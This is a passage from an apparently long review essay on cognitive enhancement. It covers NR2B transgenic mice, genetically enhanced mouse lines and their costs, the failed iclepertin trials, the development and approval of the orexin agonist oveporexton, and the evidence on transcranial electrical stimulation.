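| Recognising an object | After 1 day and 3 days | After 1 hour and 1 week |
| Finding the platform | In the second and third sessions, and after the third when some landmarks were missing | After the fifth session |
| Remembering which arm of a maze they had just visited | After a 3-minute delay | After a 5-minute delay |

The rats learned faster and forgot more slowly, but with enough practice ordinary rats caught up.

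An attempt at Oxford was less successful. Hoon (2011), in *The Effect of Manipulating the Expression of the NR2B Subunit*, used mice supplied by Tsien and tested both sexes because the original study had used only males. In the water maze, 17 transgenic males took an average of 39 seconds to reach the platform, and 12 ordinary males took 54. Transgenic females were slower than ordinary ones, averaging 50 seconds against 32, with 17 mice in each group. Averaged over both sexes, the gene made no difference. In a second set of mice, it made no difference in either sex, although laboratory checks confirmed that NR2B levels were raised. The object test showed no benefit either. Hoon could not explain the discrepancy but suggested that the animals' housing might have contributed, which would fit the 2001 result. Other groups did find improvements, for instance in memory for smells, so the original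 finding is probably real, but it may depend heavily on how the animals live.

Tsien's laboratory later found that its explanation was at least partly wrong. Two differences between NR2B and NR2A might matter. NR2B's channel stays open longer, and its tail, which lies inside the cell, binds different signalling molecules. Jacobs, Cui and colleagues (2014), in *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning*, separated the two differences by swapping the tails. Three days after the mice had seen an object, the researchers measured how much of their exploring time the mice spent on a new one, where 50% would mean no memory of the old one.

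| Extra subunit | Channel | Tail | Time on new object | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48% | 10 |
| NR2B | Long opening | NR2B | 68% | 7 |
| NR2A with NR2B's tail | Short opening | NR2B | 63% | 14 |
| NR2B with NR2A's tail | Long opening | NR2A | 53% | 8 |

The NR2B tail helped mice remember when it was attached to either the NR2B or the NR2A channel, and the longer opening time did not help without that tail. But the tail also needs a channel that detects coincidence well. Magnesium blocks the channel of another subunit, NR2D, less firmly, and when the researchers attached the NR2B tail to it, the mice had worse memory than ordinary mice. A day after seeing an object, they spent 44% of their time on a new one, compared with 67% for ordinary mice. The tail also does not account for all of NR2B's benefit. A day after a shock, mice with complete extra NR2B froze more than ordinary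 mice in the chamber, but mice with the NR2B tail on an NR2A channel did not. A 2023 review, *GluN2B-containing NMDARs in the mammalian brain*, still treated the source of NR2B's benefit as an open question.

The researchers chose the right subunit, but their theory of why it mattered may have been wrong. This made no difference in the mice, because adding the whole gene adds both the channel and the tail. But the pill Tsien hoped for in 1999 would only make the channel stay open longer, which is the less important property if the 2014 experiment is right.

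The mouse results are also hard to compare with those of drug trials in people. If the margins that Jacobs and colleagues reported are standard errors, the gap between 48% and 68% is an SMD of about 1.6, nearly eight times the pooled estimate for methylphenidate in people. This estimate is very rough because the groups were so small. The mice were also almost identical genetically and had grown up in the same conditions, so their scores varied less than people's would, and dividing the gap by a smaller spread gives a larger SMD. The gap appeared when the mice were tested after three days, but after one day the two groups scored the same.

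### Forty-seven kinds of mice

The Doogie mice are one example among many. Lee lists 47 kinds of genetically altered mice with better memory. Some have more active receptors for glutamate, some release more transmitter, and some have weaker inhibition. In others, the mutation affects how neurons switch genes on, make proteins or remodel the material around their synapses. In 26 of the 47, researchers improved memory by deleting a gene. Why evolution has kept these genes is a separate question.

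Researchers had measured LTP in 38 of these lines and found more of it in 36. Lee takes this as evidence that LTP is central to memory, and it is impressive evidence. But designing an enhancement requires the reverse inference, from more LTP to better memory, and the evidence for that is weaker. Lee also lists 13 lines with more LTP and no improvement in memory, 12 of which did worse than ordinary mice on at least one test. Mice that lack PSD-95, a protein that helps anchor receptors at the synapse, have dramatically more hippocampal LTP but severe problems with spatial learning. Lee points out that most of these mutations also disturb other things, so they do not prove that LTP is unimportant. They do show that knowing a mutation strengthens LTP is not enough to predict whether the animal will become better or worse at learning.

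In *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription*, Lissek (2024) describes more recent examples. In some, researchers used viruses to carry extra genes into the hippocampus of young adult mice, so enhancing mice does not require altering an embryo. But Lissek calls improvement beyond the normal level highly challenging, partly because the body adjusts to counteract a drug that acts on one or a few molecules.

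Published lists such as Lee's probably make enhancement look easier than it is, because leaving failures unpublished and choosing among several tests can inflate results, as in drug trials. Lee also says that most mutations researchers have tried impair brain function. Still, too many laboratories have reported too many successes for all of them to be flukes.

### The costs

Two years after the first report, researchers found that the Doogie mice were more sensitive to lasting pain (Stull, *Better Mouse Memory Comes at a Price*). The mice reacted normally to brief pain, but they responded more strongly than ordinary mice after an injection that inflamed a paw. With one of the two irritants used, they were still more sensitive to touch three days later (*Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*). The extra NR2B was present throughout the forebrain,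 including areas that process pain, where it also strengthened the responses of NMDA receptors. Chronic pain may depend on some of the same synaptic changes as memory. If so, a treatment that makes all forebrain synapses easier to strengthen will also strengthen some that contribute to chronic pain.

Other enhanced mice are slow to adjust when conditions change. Mice without the protein FKBP12 have stronger fear memories, but they are slow to learn the platform's new position when researchers move it in the water maze. They also prefer familiar objects to new ones and repeatedly bury marbles. Mice with extra AC1, an enzyme that helps turn calcium signals into lasting changes, recognise objects better but take longer to stop fearing a chamber that has become safe. In two of Lee's 47 lines, the same mutation improved performance in the water maze and impaired fear memory.

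Mice without the gene RGS14 have LTP in a part of the hippocampus that normally shows none. They learn the water maze faster and recognise objects better, and the researchers found no harm. Serena Dudek, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Knocking Out a "Dumb" Gene Boosts Memory in Mice* that there ought to be a downside, and joked that the mice might be hallucinating without anyone being able to tell. Researchers can find only the harms they test for. Nobody looked for the Doogie mice's pain in the original memory experiments, and a mouse in a clean cage with free food may never face the situations in which a downside would appear.

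### What a maze measures

All these claims of better memory depend on a few tests, and each measures something besides memory. The water maze is scored by swimming time, and an anxious mouse may waste time swimming along the wall. In Hoon's first set of mice, the transgenic males entered the middle of a brightly lit arena sooner than ordinary males, a sign of low anxiety, while the transgenic females tended to enter it later than ordinary females. The water maze results followed the same pattern, so anxiety may explain part of the difference in swimming times. Tang and colleagues had a better measure. They removed the platform after three sessions and found that the transgenic mice searched more than ordinary mice in the part of the pool where it had been. After six sessions, ordinary mice searched there just as much.

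The Doogie mice's results in fear conditioning were probably not due to greater sensitivity to the shock, which makes a mouse freeze more even if its memory is no better. The mice reacted normally to brief pain and froze no more than other mice immediately after the shock.

If the tests measured memory, they measured how quickly an animal learns a single fact, such as where the platform is, and how long it remembers it. None requires the animal to combine several facts or solve an unfamiliar kind of problem. The nearest human equivalent is probably the 72-word list in the trial by Repantis and colleagues, where methylphenidate improved recall a day later but produced no reliable gain in reasoning. The maze that tests memory for a recent visit comes closer to human working memory, but the rats' advantage appeared after three minutes, whereas people hold items in working memory for seconds.

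Tang and colleagues went further and concluded that it was feasible to enhance "intelligence and memory in mammals". Their evidence supports the claim about memory, but a mouse that remembers an object for three days instead of one is not evidence of far transfer from memory to intelligence. Such transfer is conceivable, since a child who learned everything a little faster would know more after ten years at school, and knowledge helps with many kinds of reasoning.

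### Iclepertin

Making NMDA receptors more active in people is risky because too much calcium can kill neurons. A safer option may be to raise the level of glycine. To open, the receptor must bind both glutamate and a second molecule, usually glycine or D-serine. Boehringer Ingelheim's drug iclepertin blocks GlyT1, a transporter protein that removes glycine from the synapse. Glycine then builds up, which should strengthen the receptor's response. Glycine cannot open the channel by itself, so the receptor still responds only when glutamate arrives while the receiving neuron is active.

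Boehringer tested iclepertin in people with schizophrenia. Regulators approve drugs only for diseases, and Boehringer chose this one because many people with schizophrenia have trouble with memory, attention and problem-solving, and one hypothesis attributes these problems to underactive NMDA receptors. In rodents, the drug had improved working memory and the ability to recognise other animals (Psychiatric Times' *Iclepertin Found Ineffective in Treating Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia* (2025)).

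The first large trial in patients had encouraging results. It was a phase 2 trial, the stage at which companies look for signs of benefit and choose a dose. About 85 patients took each of four doses for 12 weeks, and 170 took a placebo. The main measure was a set of ten tests, scored so that the general population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Patients on 10 mg improved by 1.98 points more than those on placebo (95% interval 0.43 to 3.53), and those on 25 mg by 1.73 points more. Wolfgang Fleischhacker, who led the trial, told MDedge that it was the first to show convincingly that any new compound helped with these problems.

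Boehringer Ingelheim then ran three phase 3 trials, which are meant to confirm a benefit in many more patients. In January 2025 it announced that all three had failed, and it immediately stopped a long-term extension trial. The programme had enrolled 1,840 patients in 41 countries, more than any earlier programme for cognitive impairment in schizophrenia. *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin for cognitive impairment associated with schizophrenia* (Keefe, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. After 26 weeks, the difference between 10 mg of iclepertin and placebo was 0.127 points, with an interval from −0.396 to 0.650. Even the top of that range is only a third of the gain in phase 2.

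In one of the trials, reported in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A phase III randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled parallel group trial* (2025), patients began with an average score of about 28.7, roughly two standard deviations below the general population. Those on iclepertin improved by 2.28 points and those on placebo by 2.22. Without the placebo group, the drug would have appeared to work, but the patients probably improved through practice at the tests or for other reasons unrelated to the drug.

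The phase 2 result was less impressive than it looked. The published effect size for 10 mg was 0.34, which implies dividing the gain of 1.98 points by about 6, roughly the standard deviation of patients' improvement. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 14 in the later trial. Dividing by 14 gives an SMD of 0.14, which is tiny. Companies also tend to take forward the doses that did best, and the best result among several doses is likely to be partly luck. Small trials of stimulants have the same problem, but they cost far less.

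Keefe and colleagues concluded that raising glycine or D-serine "may not be sufficient" to treat these problems in the broad population of patients. The trials are weaker evidence about the approach used in the Doogie mice. Iclepertin does not add NR2B, lengthen the time window in which the receptor can detect coincident signals, or supply the tail that seems to matter. It also acts on every type of NMDA receptor throughout the brain, in adults whose brains have already developed. The trials showed that one way of making the receptor more active did not work at one dose, but they did not test whether extra NR2B would help a person.

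These trials were also in patients, so they are only indirect evidence about healthy people. The failure would be especially discouraging if the patients' NMDA receptors were underactive, since they should then have had the most to gain. But that hypothesis may be wrong, or true only of some patients. All the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, and about a fifth were taking benzodiazepines, sedatives that can impair memory. A drug that failed in them might still work in healthy people, though the phase 3 trials did not test this and give no reason to expect it.

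### Two drugs further along the pathway

For a memory to last, the calcium signal has to reach the cell's nucleus and switch on genes there. A protein called CREB does much of this, and many of the mutations on Lee's list make CREB more active. Drug developers have tried to target CREB in two ways.

Cells need a protein called eIF2 to start making other proteins. When a cell attaches a phosphate group to part of eIF2, most protein production slows, but the cell makes more ATF4, which restrains CREB. When researchers partly blocked this step in mice, the animals learned better in several tests, and weaker stimulation was enough to produce long-lasting LTP. ISRIB, an experimental compound, counters the effects of the phosphate group. Companies have tested later drugs of the same kind mainly in neurological diseases such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the neurons that control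 movement. Even if those trials succeeded, they would provide little evidence about memory in healthy people.

The other route is through cyclic AMP, a small molecule that carries the calcium signal towards CREB. The enzyme PDE4D breaks it down, and mice without the enzyme do better in mazes and on the object test. The drug zatolmilast partly blocks PDE4D. As expected from this mechanism, single doses raised cyclic AMP in the brain, prolonged LTP and improved long-term memory in mice with a human version of the enzyme, according to *Clinical Development of Targeted Fragile X Syndrome Treatments*.

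Zatolmilast's developers have concentrated on fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability in which cyclic AMP is low. In a small phase 2 trial designed mainly to check safety, 30 men with the syndrome improved in reading and vocabulary, and their carers reported better language and daily functioning (*Fragile X Syndrome*). By 2025 the drug had reached phase 3, the stage at which iclepertin failed.

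Unlike iclepertin, zatolmilast also has a positive result in people without a disease. *The Emerging Role of Phosphodiesterase Inhibitors in Fragile X Syndrome*, a 2025 review, reports that it improved working memory in healthy older adults. This is closer to enhancement than anything in the schizophrenia trials. But working memory declines with age, so the drug may have restored some of what these people had lost, and the result does not show that it would improve a healthy young adult's working memory.

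## Orexin: a case where knowing the mechanism led to a working drug

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved oveporexton, a drug that came from the kind of reasoning that had failed with iclepertin. Biologists discovered orexin, a brain signal that keeps people awake, and traced type 1 narcolepsy to its loss. Chemists then made a pill that mimics orexin. Type 1 is the form of narcolepsy that also causes cataplexy, a sudden muscle weakness that laughter or another strong emotion can trigger.

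### Dogs, mice and people

Two laboratories independently reported the discovery of orexin in 1998, and neither had been looking for the cause of a sleep disorder. Saper (2026) describes their methods in *Mignot and Yanagisawa win Lasker prize*. Luis de Lecea and Greg Sutcliffe searched for peptides, or small proteins, that are especially abundant in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Masashi Yanagisawa and Takeshi Sakurai searched for the unknown natural molecules that activate "orphan" receptors. De Lecea and Sutcliffe named the peptides hypocretins. Yanagisawa and Sakurai found that the peptides affected appetite and named them orexins, after the Greek word for appetite, as *Orexin Receptor Multimerization versus Functional Interactions* explains.

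Emmanuel Mignot, now at Stanford, had meanwhile spent years studying Doberman pinschers with inherited narcolepsy. He recalled in an interview noticing that a faint band on a DNA test appeared in every sick dog in one large family (季, 2026, *对话诺奖“潜力股”米尼奥*). Following up that clue took ten years, and in 1999 his team found the mutated gene, which encodes the orexin 2 receptor, one of the two orexin receptors. Yanagisawa's group, which had been studying feeding, deleted the orexin gene in mice and saw sleep attacks at night, when mice are normally active (*Fifty-five years in sleep research*). In 2000 researchers reported that people with type 1 narcolepsy had lost most of the neurons that make orexin. An immune attack probably kills these cells, but the details are still in dispute.

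The dogs made orexin but had a defective receptor for it, the mice had working receptors but no orexin, and the patients had lost the cells that make it. All three had much the same illness, which is very strong evidence that disrupting the orexin pathway causes it, and more consistent evidence than there ever was for LTP.

Orexin neurons are few, but their fibres reach many of the cell clusters that release neuromodulators, including noradrenaline and histamine. The neurons help keep those clusters active through the day and stop the brain from suddenly entering dreaming sleep. Amphetamine and modafinil act later in this pathway, on the neuromodulators themselves.

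### From a peptide to a pill

Doctors cannot give patients orexin itself, because it does not pass from the blood into the brain. They needed a smaller molecule that activates the same receptor (an agonist). Chemists knew the target, but not what that molecule should look like. *Discovery of TAK-925 as a Potent, Selective, and Brain-Penetrant Orexin 2 Receptor* (Fujimoto, Rikimaru and colleagues, 2022) describes how chemists at the Japanese company Takeda tested a large collection of compounds automatically, picked one that worked and modified it. The result was danavorexton, which patients had to receive through a drip.

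It was also unclear whether the receptors would still respond in people who had lived without orexin for years. Evans, Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Orexin 2 receptor–selective agonist danavorexton improves narcolepsy phenotype in a mouse model*, found that they did. The main measure was the Maintenance of Wakefulness Test, in which a person reclines in a dim room with nothing to do and tries to stay awake. Each session ends after 40 minutes, and staying awake for at least 20 counts as normal. All five type 1 patients on the higher of two doses stayed awake for the full 40 minutes in every session on both the first and seventh days.

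Takeda's first agonist in pill form, TAK-994, was also effective, but it damaged some patients' livers. *Orexin-2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* (Alzahrani and Harbi, 2026) reviews the trial, which assigned 73 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for eight weeks. Patients on the drug stayed awake 26 to 35 minutes longer than those on placebo and had 80% to 95% fewer attacks of cataplexy. But five patients had large rises in liver enzymes, and three of them had blood results that indicated a risk of liver failure. Takeda stopped the trial early and had the main result for only 41 patients, so the figures are imprecise. Later laboratory work suggested that the body turns TAK-994 into products that damage the liver by binding to proteins. Researchers found no orexin receptors in human liver tissue, so the damage probably came from this particular molecule rather than from activating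 orexin receptors.

Takeda's next pill was oveporexton (TAK-861). In an eight-week phase 2 trial, 112 patients took either a placebo or oveporexton on one of four dosing schedules. MedPath's *Takeda's Oveporexton Shows Promising Results in Phase 2b Trial for Narcolepsy* reports that patients on all four schedules stayed awake longer than those on placebo, with average times in the range of healthy people. The liver problem did not recur. Two 12-week phase 3 trials followed, with 168 and 105 patients.

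| Trial and dose, twice a day | Extra minutes awake compared with placebo (95% interval) | Cataplexy attacks, as a share of the placebo rate | Stayed awake 20 minutes or more: drug, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Light, 1 mg | 13.8 (10.2 to 17.4) | 34% | 48%, 6% |
| First Light, 2 mg | 17.2 (13.7 to 20.7) | 38% | 56%, 6% |
| Radiant Light, 2 mg | 20.1 (16.6 to 23.6) | 25% | 69%, 0% |

The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 9 minutes, which makes the SMDs roughly 1.5 to 2.3. Methylphenidate's pooled effect on the test scores of rested adults is about a tenth as large. The comparison is loose, because the larger effects were measured in sleepy patients trying to stay awake and the smaller one in healthy people solving problems, but no drug has come close to an SMD of 2 on problem-solving tasks.

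Between 55% and 60% of patients taking the drug had insomnia, compared with 1% on placebo, and more than half had to urinate more often. Most of the insomnia began within two days and passed within a week, but about a sixth of cases were still going on when the trials ended. Many patients can tell from these side effects that they are on the drug, so their own reports of sleepiness and cataplexy may be too favourable. This bias is less of a concern with a timed test of staying awake. No trial has yet compared an orexin agonist directly with modafinil or the older stimulants, so we don't yet know whether a drug aimed at the cause of narcolepsy works better than drugs that doctors adopted before anyone knew the cause.

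China approved oveporexton on 22 July 2026, the FDA on 5 August and Japan on 24 August. It went on sale in the United States as a controlled drug on 12 November (Kuntz 2026, *Oveporexton Now Available*), 28 years after the discovery of orexin. Those 28 years included 15 years of failed formulations, according to Park (2026) in *FDA Approves First Drug to Treat a Cause of Narcolepsy*.

### Is it enhancement?

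Oveporexton treats type 1 narcolepsy, and its effects on patients' thinking are probably part of that treatment. In the phase 2 trial, patients on the drug did better than those on placebo on tests of attention, memory for images and executive function. Alzahrani and Harbi note that these tests were exploratory and that patients may have improved simply because they were less sleepy.

But the drugs do more than replace missing orexin. Most people with type 2 narcolepsy, which does not involve cataplexy, have normal orexin levels, and danavorexton still kept them awake 22 to 30 minutes longer than placebo on the first day. It also works in healthy people who have missed a night's sleep:

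- *Danavorexton.* Eighteen healthy men stayed awake for an average of 9 minutes on placebo, 21 on a low dose and 32 on a high one (*Orexin 2 receptor-selective agonist danavorexton (TAK-925) promotes wakefulness in non-human primates* (2023)).
- *Oveporexton.* Eleven healthy men took pills at 11 pm and 3 am. They stayed awake 18 minutes longer than on placebo with the low dose and 19 minutes longer with the high one. Most of them lasted the full 40 minutes in all four sessions of the night, which only one man managed on placebo (NeurologyLive's *Takeda’s TAK-861 Shows Promise in Improving Wakefulness in Phase 1 Trial*).
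- *ORX750, from the company Centessa.* In groups of eight to ten people, the gain over placebo rose from 8 minutes at the lowest dose to 23 at the highest (Hartman, Kong and colleagues, in *Phase 1 Clinical Data with Orexin Receptor 2 (OX2R) Agonist, ORX750*).

The men in the oveporexton trial took 20 or 40 mg in a night, five or ten times the current maximum daily dose for patients. A brain that makes its own orexin may need a higher dose. Mice without orexin neurons responded to a third of the danavorexton dose that ordinary mice needed.

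These volunteers were tired, and the drugs restored some of their lost alertness. A surgeon on a night shift might value that highly, and it would count as enhancement on the broadest definition. There is almost no evidence of enhancement in the demanding sense. Evans and colleagues also enrolled 68 healthy people, but mainly to check safety, and they tested wakefulness in the patients. A rested person can usually stay awake through most of a 40-minute daytime session without a drug, so the test on which these drugs do best leaves little room for improvement.

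Staying awake longer also does not guarantee better performance. Evans and colleagues gave their tiny groups of patients a reaction-time test that counts lapses of attention. People with type 1 narcolepsy had far fewer lapses on danavorexton, but those with type 2 showed no clear change, even though the drug kept them awake much longer. Danavorexton did improve attention in another small trial, of people who are excessively sleepy despite mostly normal orexin (*Safety and pharmacodynamics of a single infusion of danavorexton in adults*). For rested adults, the best available guide is probably modafinil, which also promotes wakefulness and has only a very small effect on their thinking.

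Researchers have started to test more directly whether orexin agonists improve thinking, though again in patients. *Orexin 2 Receptor Agonism for ADHD* (Mattingly, 2026) reports that the agonist ALKS 7290 improved symptoms and what it calls cognitive biomarkers in a two-week trial of 50 adults with ADHD. The paper gives no effect sizes, and a longer phase 2 trial is meant to test whether the result holds up.

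### People who need less sleep

A few families seem to inherit an effect similar to taking the drug permanently. In 2009 Ying-Hui Fu's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, described a mother and daughter with a rare variant of the gene DEC2. They slept about 6¼ hours a night, while relatives without the variant slept about 8. Mice given the human variant also slept less. In 2018 the laboratory linked the effect to orexin. The variant protein suppresses the orexin gene less than the normal DEC2 protein does, and mice carrying the variant made more orexin. The laboratory has also found short-sleep variants in other genes. Mice with one of these, in the gene NPSR1, could still remember a frightening experience after losing sleep, while ordinary mice could not.

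Sleeping 1.8 hours less each night adds about 650 waking hours a year. If the carriers suffer no harm, that is a large benefit, and drug developers would like to copy it. But the benefit is extra time, and nobody has shown that carriers reason better than well-rested people without the variants.

Even the effect on sleep is uncertain in people. Researchers found these families because they slept so little, which makes any variant they carry appear to have a strong effect. In 2022 Michael Weedon and colleagues looked for the reported variants in about 190,000 people from the general population and found that carriers did not sleep unusually little. The variants may matter only in combination with other genes, or some of the original families may have slept little for another reason.

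### What made the problem tractable

Narcolepsy researchers knew that a successful treatment had to reproduce the orexin signaling found in healthy people. Patients lacked orexin, but its receptor and most of the downstream pathways still worked.

The signal is also simple. Orexin neurons normally change their firing from moment to moment, and oveporexton cannot reproduce that pattern because its half-life in the blood is about 23 hours, yet it still keeps patients awake. Wakefulness apparently needs only roughly the right amount of stimulation during the day, which a pill can provide. The insomnia probably occurs because plenty of the drug is still in the blood at bedtime. A pill cannot do the same for a memory, which depends on particular synapses.

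Good measurement also helped. A trial needs about six people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 2, but nearly 400 per group for an SMD of 0.2. Danavorexton's effect was convincing with four or five patients per group. Because patients' wakefulness had already shown that the target was right, Takeda could attribute TAK-994's failure to the molecule and try another. Boehringer Ingelheim's far larger iclepertin trials failed without showing whether the theory, the dose or the choice of patients was at fault.

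Developing the drug did not require a full understanding of sleep. Researchers still do not know exactly why orexin neurons die, and they found the first useful molecule by screening. So partial understanding of the brain can be enough to improve how it works, at least when something specific has broken and the rest is intact. But a healthy person with an IQ of 100 is not known to lack any signal that a person with an IQ of 130 has, so there is no obvious receptor to target. Even if a developer guessed at one and the resulting drug added 3 IQ points, a trial would need those 400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

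## Electrical stimulation, through the scalp and through implanted electrodes

Neurons signal electrically, so researchers can try to influence them with a current instead of a drug. A pill reaches the whole brain and acts for hours, but a current can, in principle, go to one region and stop when it is switched off. Delivering it through pads on the scalp is cheap and safe enough to try on healthy students. Researchers can also use electrodes inside the brain, but surgeons implant those only in people who are ill.

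### Steady, rhythmic and random currents

In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a battery drives a steady current of 0.5 to 2 milliamps (mA) between two electrodes on the head, usually for 10 to 30 minutes. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015), in *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations*, describe the usual theory of how it works. While the current flows, it shifts the membrane voltage of the neurons below, moving those under the positive electrode closer to their firing threshold and those under the negative electrode further from it. After about seven minutes, the current should also begin to strengthen synapses under the positive electrode, through something like LTP, and weaken them under the negative one. Researchers who want to improve working memory therefore often put the positive electrode over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex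 (DLPFC), on the upper side of the frontal lobe.

Alternating current reverses direction at a frequency researchers can choose. Large groups of neurons tend to fire in rhythm, and one of these rhythms, theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), gets stronger when a task puts more load on working memory. A weak current at the same frequency should make neurons fire in time with it. Applying the current at two sites at once should also synchronize the two regions, which might help them exchange information.

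Random noise stimulation uses a current that fluctuates unpredictably, at frequencies of roughly 100 to 640 cycles a second. Noise can make a weak signal easier to detect, an effect called stochastic resonance. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and a faint signal rises from 0 to 8 and falls again. The signal alone never makes the neuron fire. If noise adds anything from −3 to +3, the neuron will sometimes fire at the signal's peaks and never when the signal is near 0, so its firing carries some information about the signal. Much stronger noise would make it fire at random. On this theory, noise should help only where signals are too weak to make neurons fire on their own, and only in the right amount.

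Scalp stimulation also has a convenient placebo. In a typical trial of random noise stimulation, the real current runs for 20 minutes and the sham current for 30 seconds, long enough to produce the same initial tingling (*Human neuronal excitation/inhibition balance explains and predicts neurostimulation induced learning benefits*).

### How much current reaches the brain

Skin conducts electricity much better than bone, so much of the current flows around the head instead of into it. *Direct effects of transcranial electric stimulation on brain circuits* (Vöröslakos, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss in human cadavers by lowering electrodes through small holes in the skull. The soft tissue of the scalp diverted about 58% of the current and the skull blocked another 16%, which left about a quarter for the brain.

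They also recorded from neurons in living rats and found that it took a field of at least 1 millivolt per millimetre (mV/mm) to change how often the cells fired. In the cadavers, a current of 2 mA, the top of the usual range, would produce only about 0.3 mV/mm. Vöröslakos and colleagues estimated that reaching 1 mV/mm would take about 6 mA at the scalp, though the line they fitted to their measurements implies a little over 7 mA.

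To test this in living people, the researchers tracked alpha waves, a strong rhythm that appears when people close their eyes. Currents of 4.5 mA and above made the waves grow and shrink in time with the stimulation. In a separate group of six people, 6 mA did the same, while 2 mA had no detectable effect. Applying 6 mA to the abdomen did not change the waves, so the effect was not simply due to a strong current waking people up. But everyone felt tingling or slight burning at 4.5 mA or more, nearly everyone reported a metallic taste, and one person left the experiment because of dizziness.

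The experiment tested only immediate effects on one rhythm. A field too weak to change how often neurons fire might still shift the timing of their pulses, or slowly alter synapses over 20 minutes. But if the direct effect is weak, other explanations for a change in test scores become more plausible. Vöröslakos and colleagues point out that current on the scalp also stimulates nerves in the skin, the retina and the organs of balance, and that people may respond to expecting stimulation.

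The folds of the human cortex cause a further problem. A rat's cortex is smooth, and most of its neurons stand at right angles to the skull, so a current affects them in roughly the same way. The human cortex is folded, so its neurons point in many directions. The same current can push one group of cells towards firing and a neighbouring group away from it, which makes the overall effect hard to predict, according to *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation*, a 2018 review.

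### The dispute over single sessions

By 2014 many laboratories had reported that one session of tDCS improved some mental ability in healthy people. Horvath and colleagues pooled these results wherever at least two research groups had studied the same outcome using the same position for the active electrode, the same timing and a sham comparison. They ran 59 analyses, covering working memory, word learning, picture naming, mental arithmetic and other tasks, and found no significant effect in any of them.

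In IEEE Spectrum's *Brain hackers beware*, Horvath said that the 20 studies of working memory "all found something, but they all found something different". One might report better accuracy, another faster reactions and another more confidence, and the effects cancelled out when he combined the studies. We would expect this pattern if the current did nothing and researchers reported whichever of several measures happened to improve.

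Price and Hamilton thought Horvath and colleagues' criteria for including studies were too restrictive, according to a later review, *Transcranial direct current stimulation*. Another researcher told BPS Research Digest that the way Horvath and colleagues grouped the studies might have hidden real effects, and expected better results once people could aim the current more accurately.

A simple calculation partly supports the critics. If tDCS does nothing, each analysis still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so 59 analyses should produce about three. If the analyses were independent, the chance of getting none would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. They are not fully independent, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that the tests were too insensitive to detect small effects. Horvath and colleagues concluded only that there was no evidence of a reliable effect, and allowed that the result of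 stimulation might depend on the state of the brain at the time.

*TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity* (2024) is a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting data. It tested a much larger claim, from an earlier study of 18 people, that tDCS improved visual working memory by about one standard deviation. In three separate sessions, 48 healthy young adults received current over the posterior parietal cortex (PPC, towards the back of the head), current over the DLPFC, and a sham. Neither kind of stimulation improved their visual working memory. An experiment of this size has a 90% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.5 but only about a one in four chance of detecting 0.2, so the result is good evidence against the original large effect but does not rule out a small one.

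### Current combined with training

Many researchers now use tDCS to help people learn from practice. If the current makes synapses easier to change, it should have the most effect on circuits a person is already using.

*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. In each trial, all participants did the same training and received either real or sham current.

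| Outcome | Trials | SMD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All measures of working memory | 23 | 0.19 (0.06 to 0.32) |
| The tasks people practised | 9 | 0.42 (0.18 to 0.67) |
| Working-memory tasks they did not practise | 19 | 0.13 (−0.04 to 0.30) |

The overall effect is about as large as methylphenidate's in rested adults. It seems to be larger on practised tasks than on unpractised ones, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The unpractised tasks were an easy test of transfer, since someone who had trained on a verbal task might take a visual version of it. The analysis did not cover reasoning or school results.

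Even these modest figures may be too high. Wang and colleagues judged only one of 40 sets of results to be at low risk of bias. They found no statistical sign of missing negative studies, but they did not search for unpublished trials. They also acknowledge that large, rigorous trials have not consistently found that real current adds anything to training. In one, researchers randomly assigned 379 older adults to 12 weeks of training with real or sham current. Scores on untrained tests rose, but real current made no significant difference.

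Some researchers do report transfer. Wards, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*, attribute it to greater similarity in how the brain represents the practised and unpractised tasks. This explanation is more specific than "the current makes the brain more plastic", so other laboratories can check it.

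### Learning numbers

Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues tested whether stimulation affects the learning of mathematics. In an experiment published in 2010, people spent six days learning that meaningless symbols stood for numbers while current flowed between their left and right parietal lobes. The researchers then tested whether people processed the new numbers automatically. Most people are slower to say which of two ordinary digits is printed larger when the digit in larger print has the lower value, because they cannot help reading the values. People who had received current in one direction showed more of this automatic processing with the new symbols than people who had received the reverse current or a sham. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, a systematic review, reports that the difference was still there six months later.

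In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh ran a similar experiment with a second stimulation site. Nineteen volunteers learned by trial and error which number each arbitrary symbol stood for, such as five for a cylinder (Gizmodo's *Boosting brain power comes at a price*). Current over the parietal cortex sped up learning but made processing of the values less automatic, while current over the DLPFC had the opposite effects. Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020), in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, treat this as evidence for a general rule that improving one mental function impairs another.

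These are large conclusions to draw from 19 people, about six for each site and six for the sham. The parietal result is also hard to reconcile with the 2010 experiment, in which current over the parietal lobes made processing more automatic. Still, few enhancement studies test for impairments at all, and other researchers have found them. Current over the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, made people worse at remembering locations after a large change of viewpoint, according to an editorial by Ebrahimzadeh and Soltanian-Zadeh (2026), in *Cognitive enhancement by brain stimulation techniques*.

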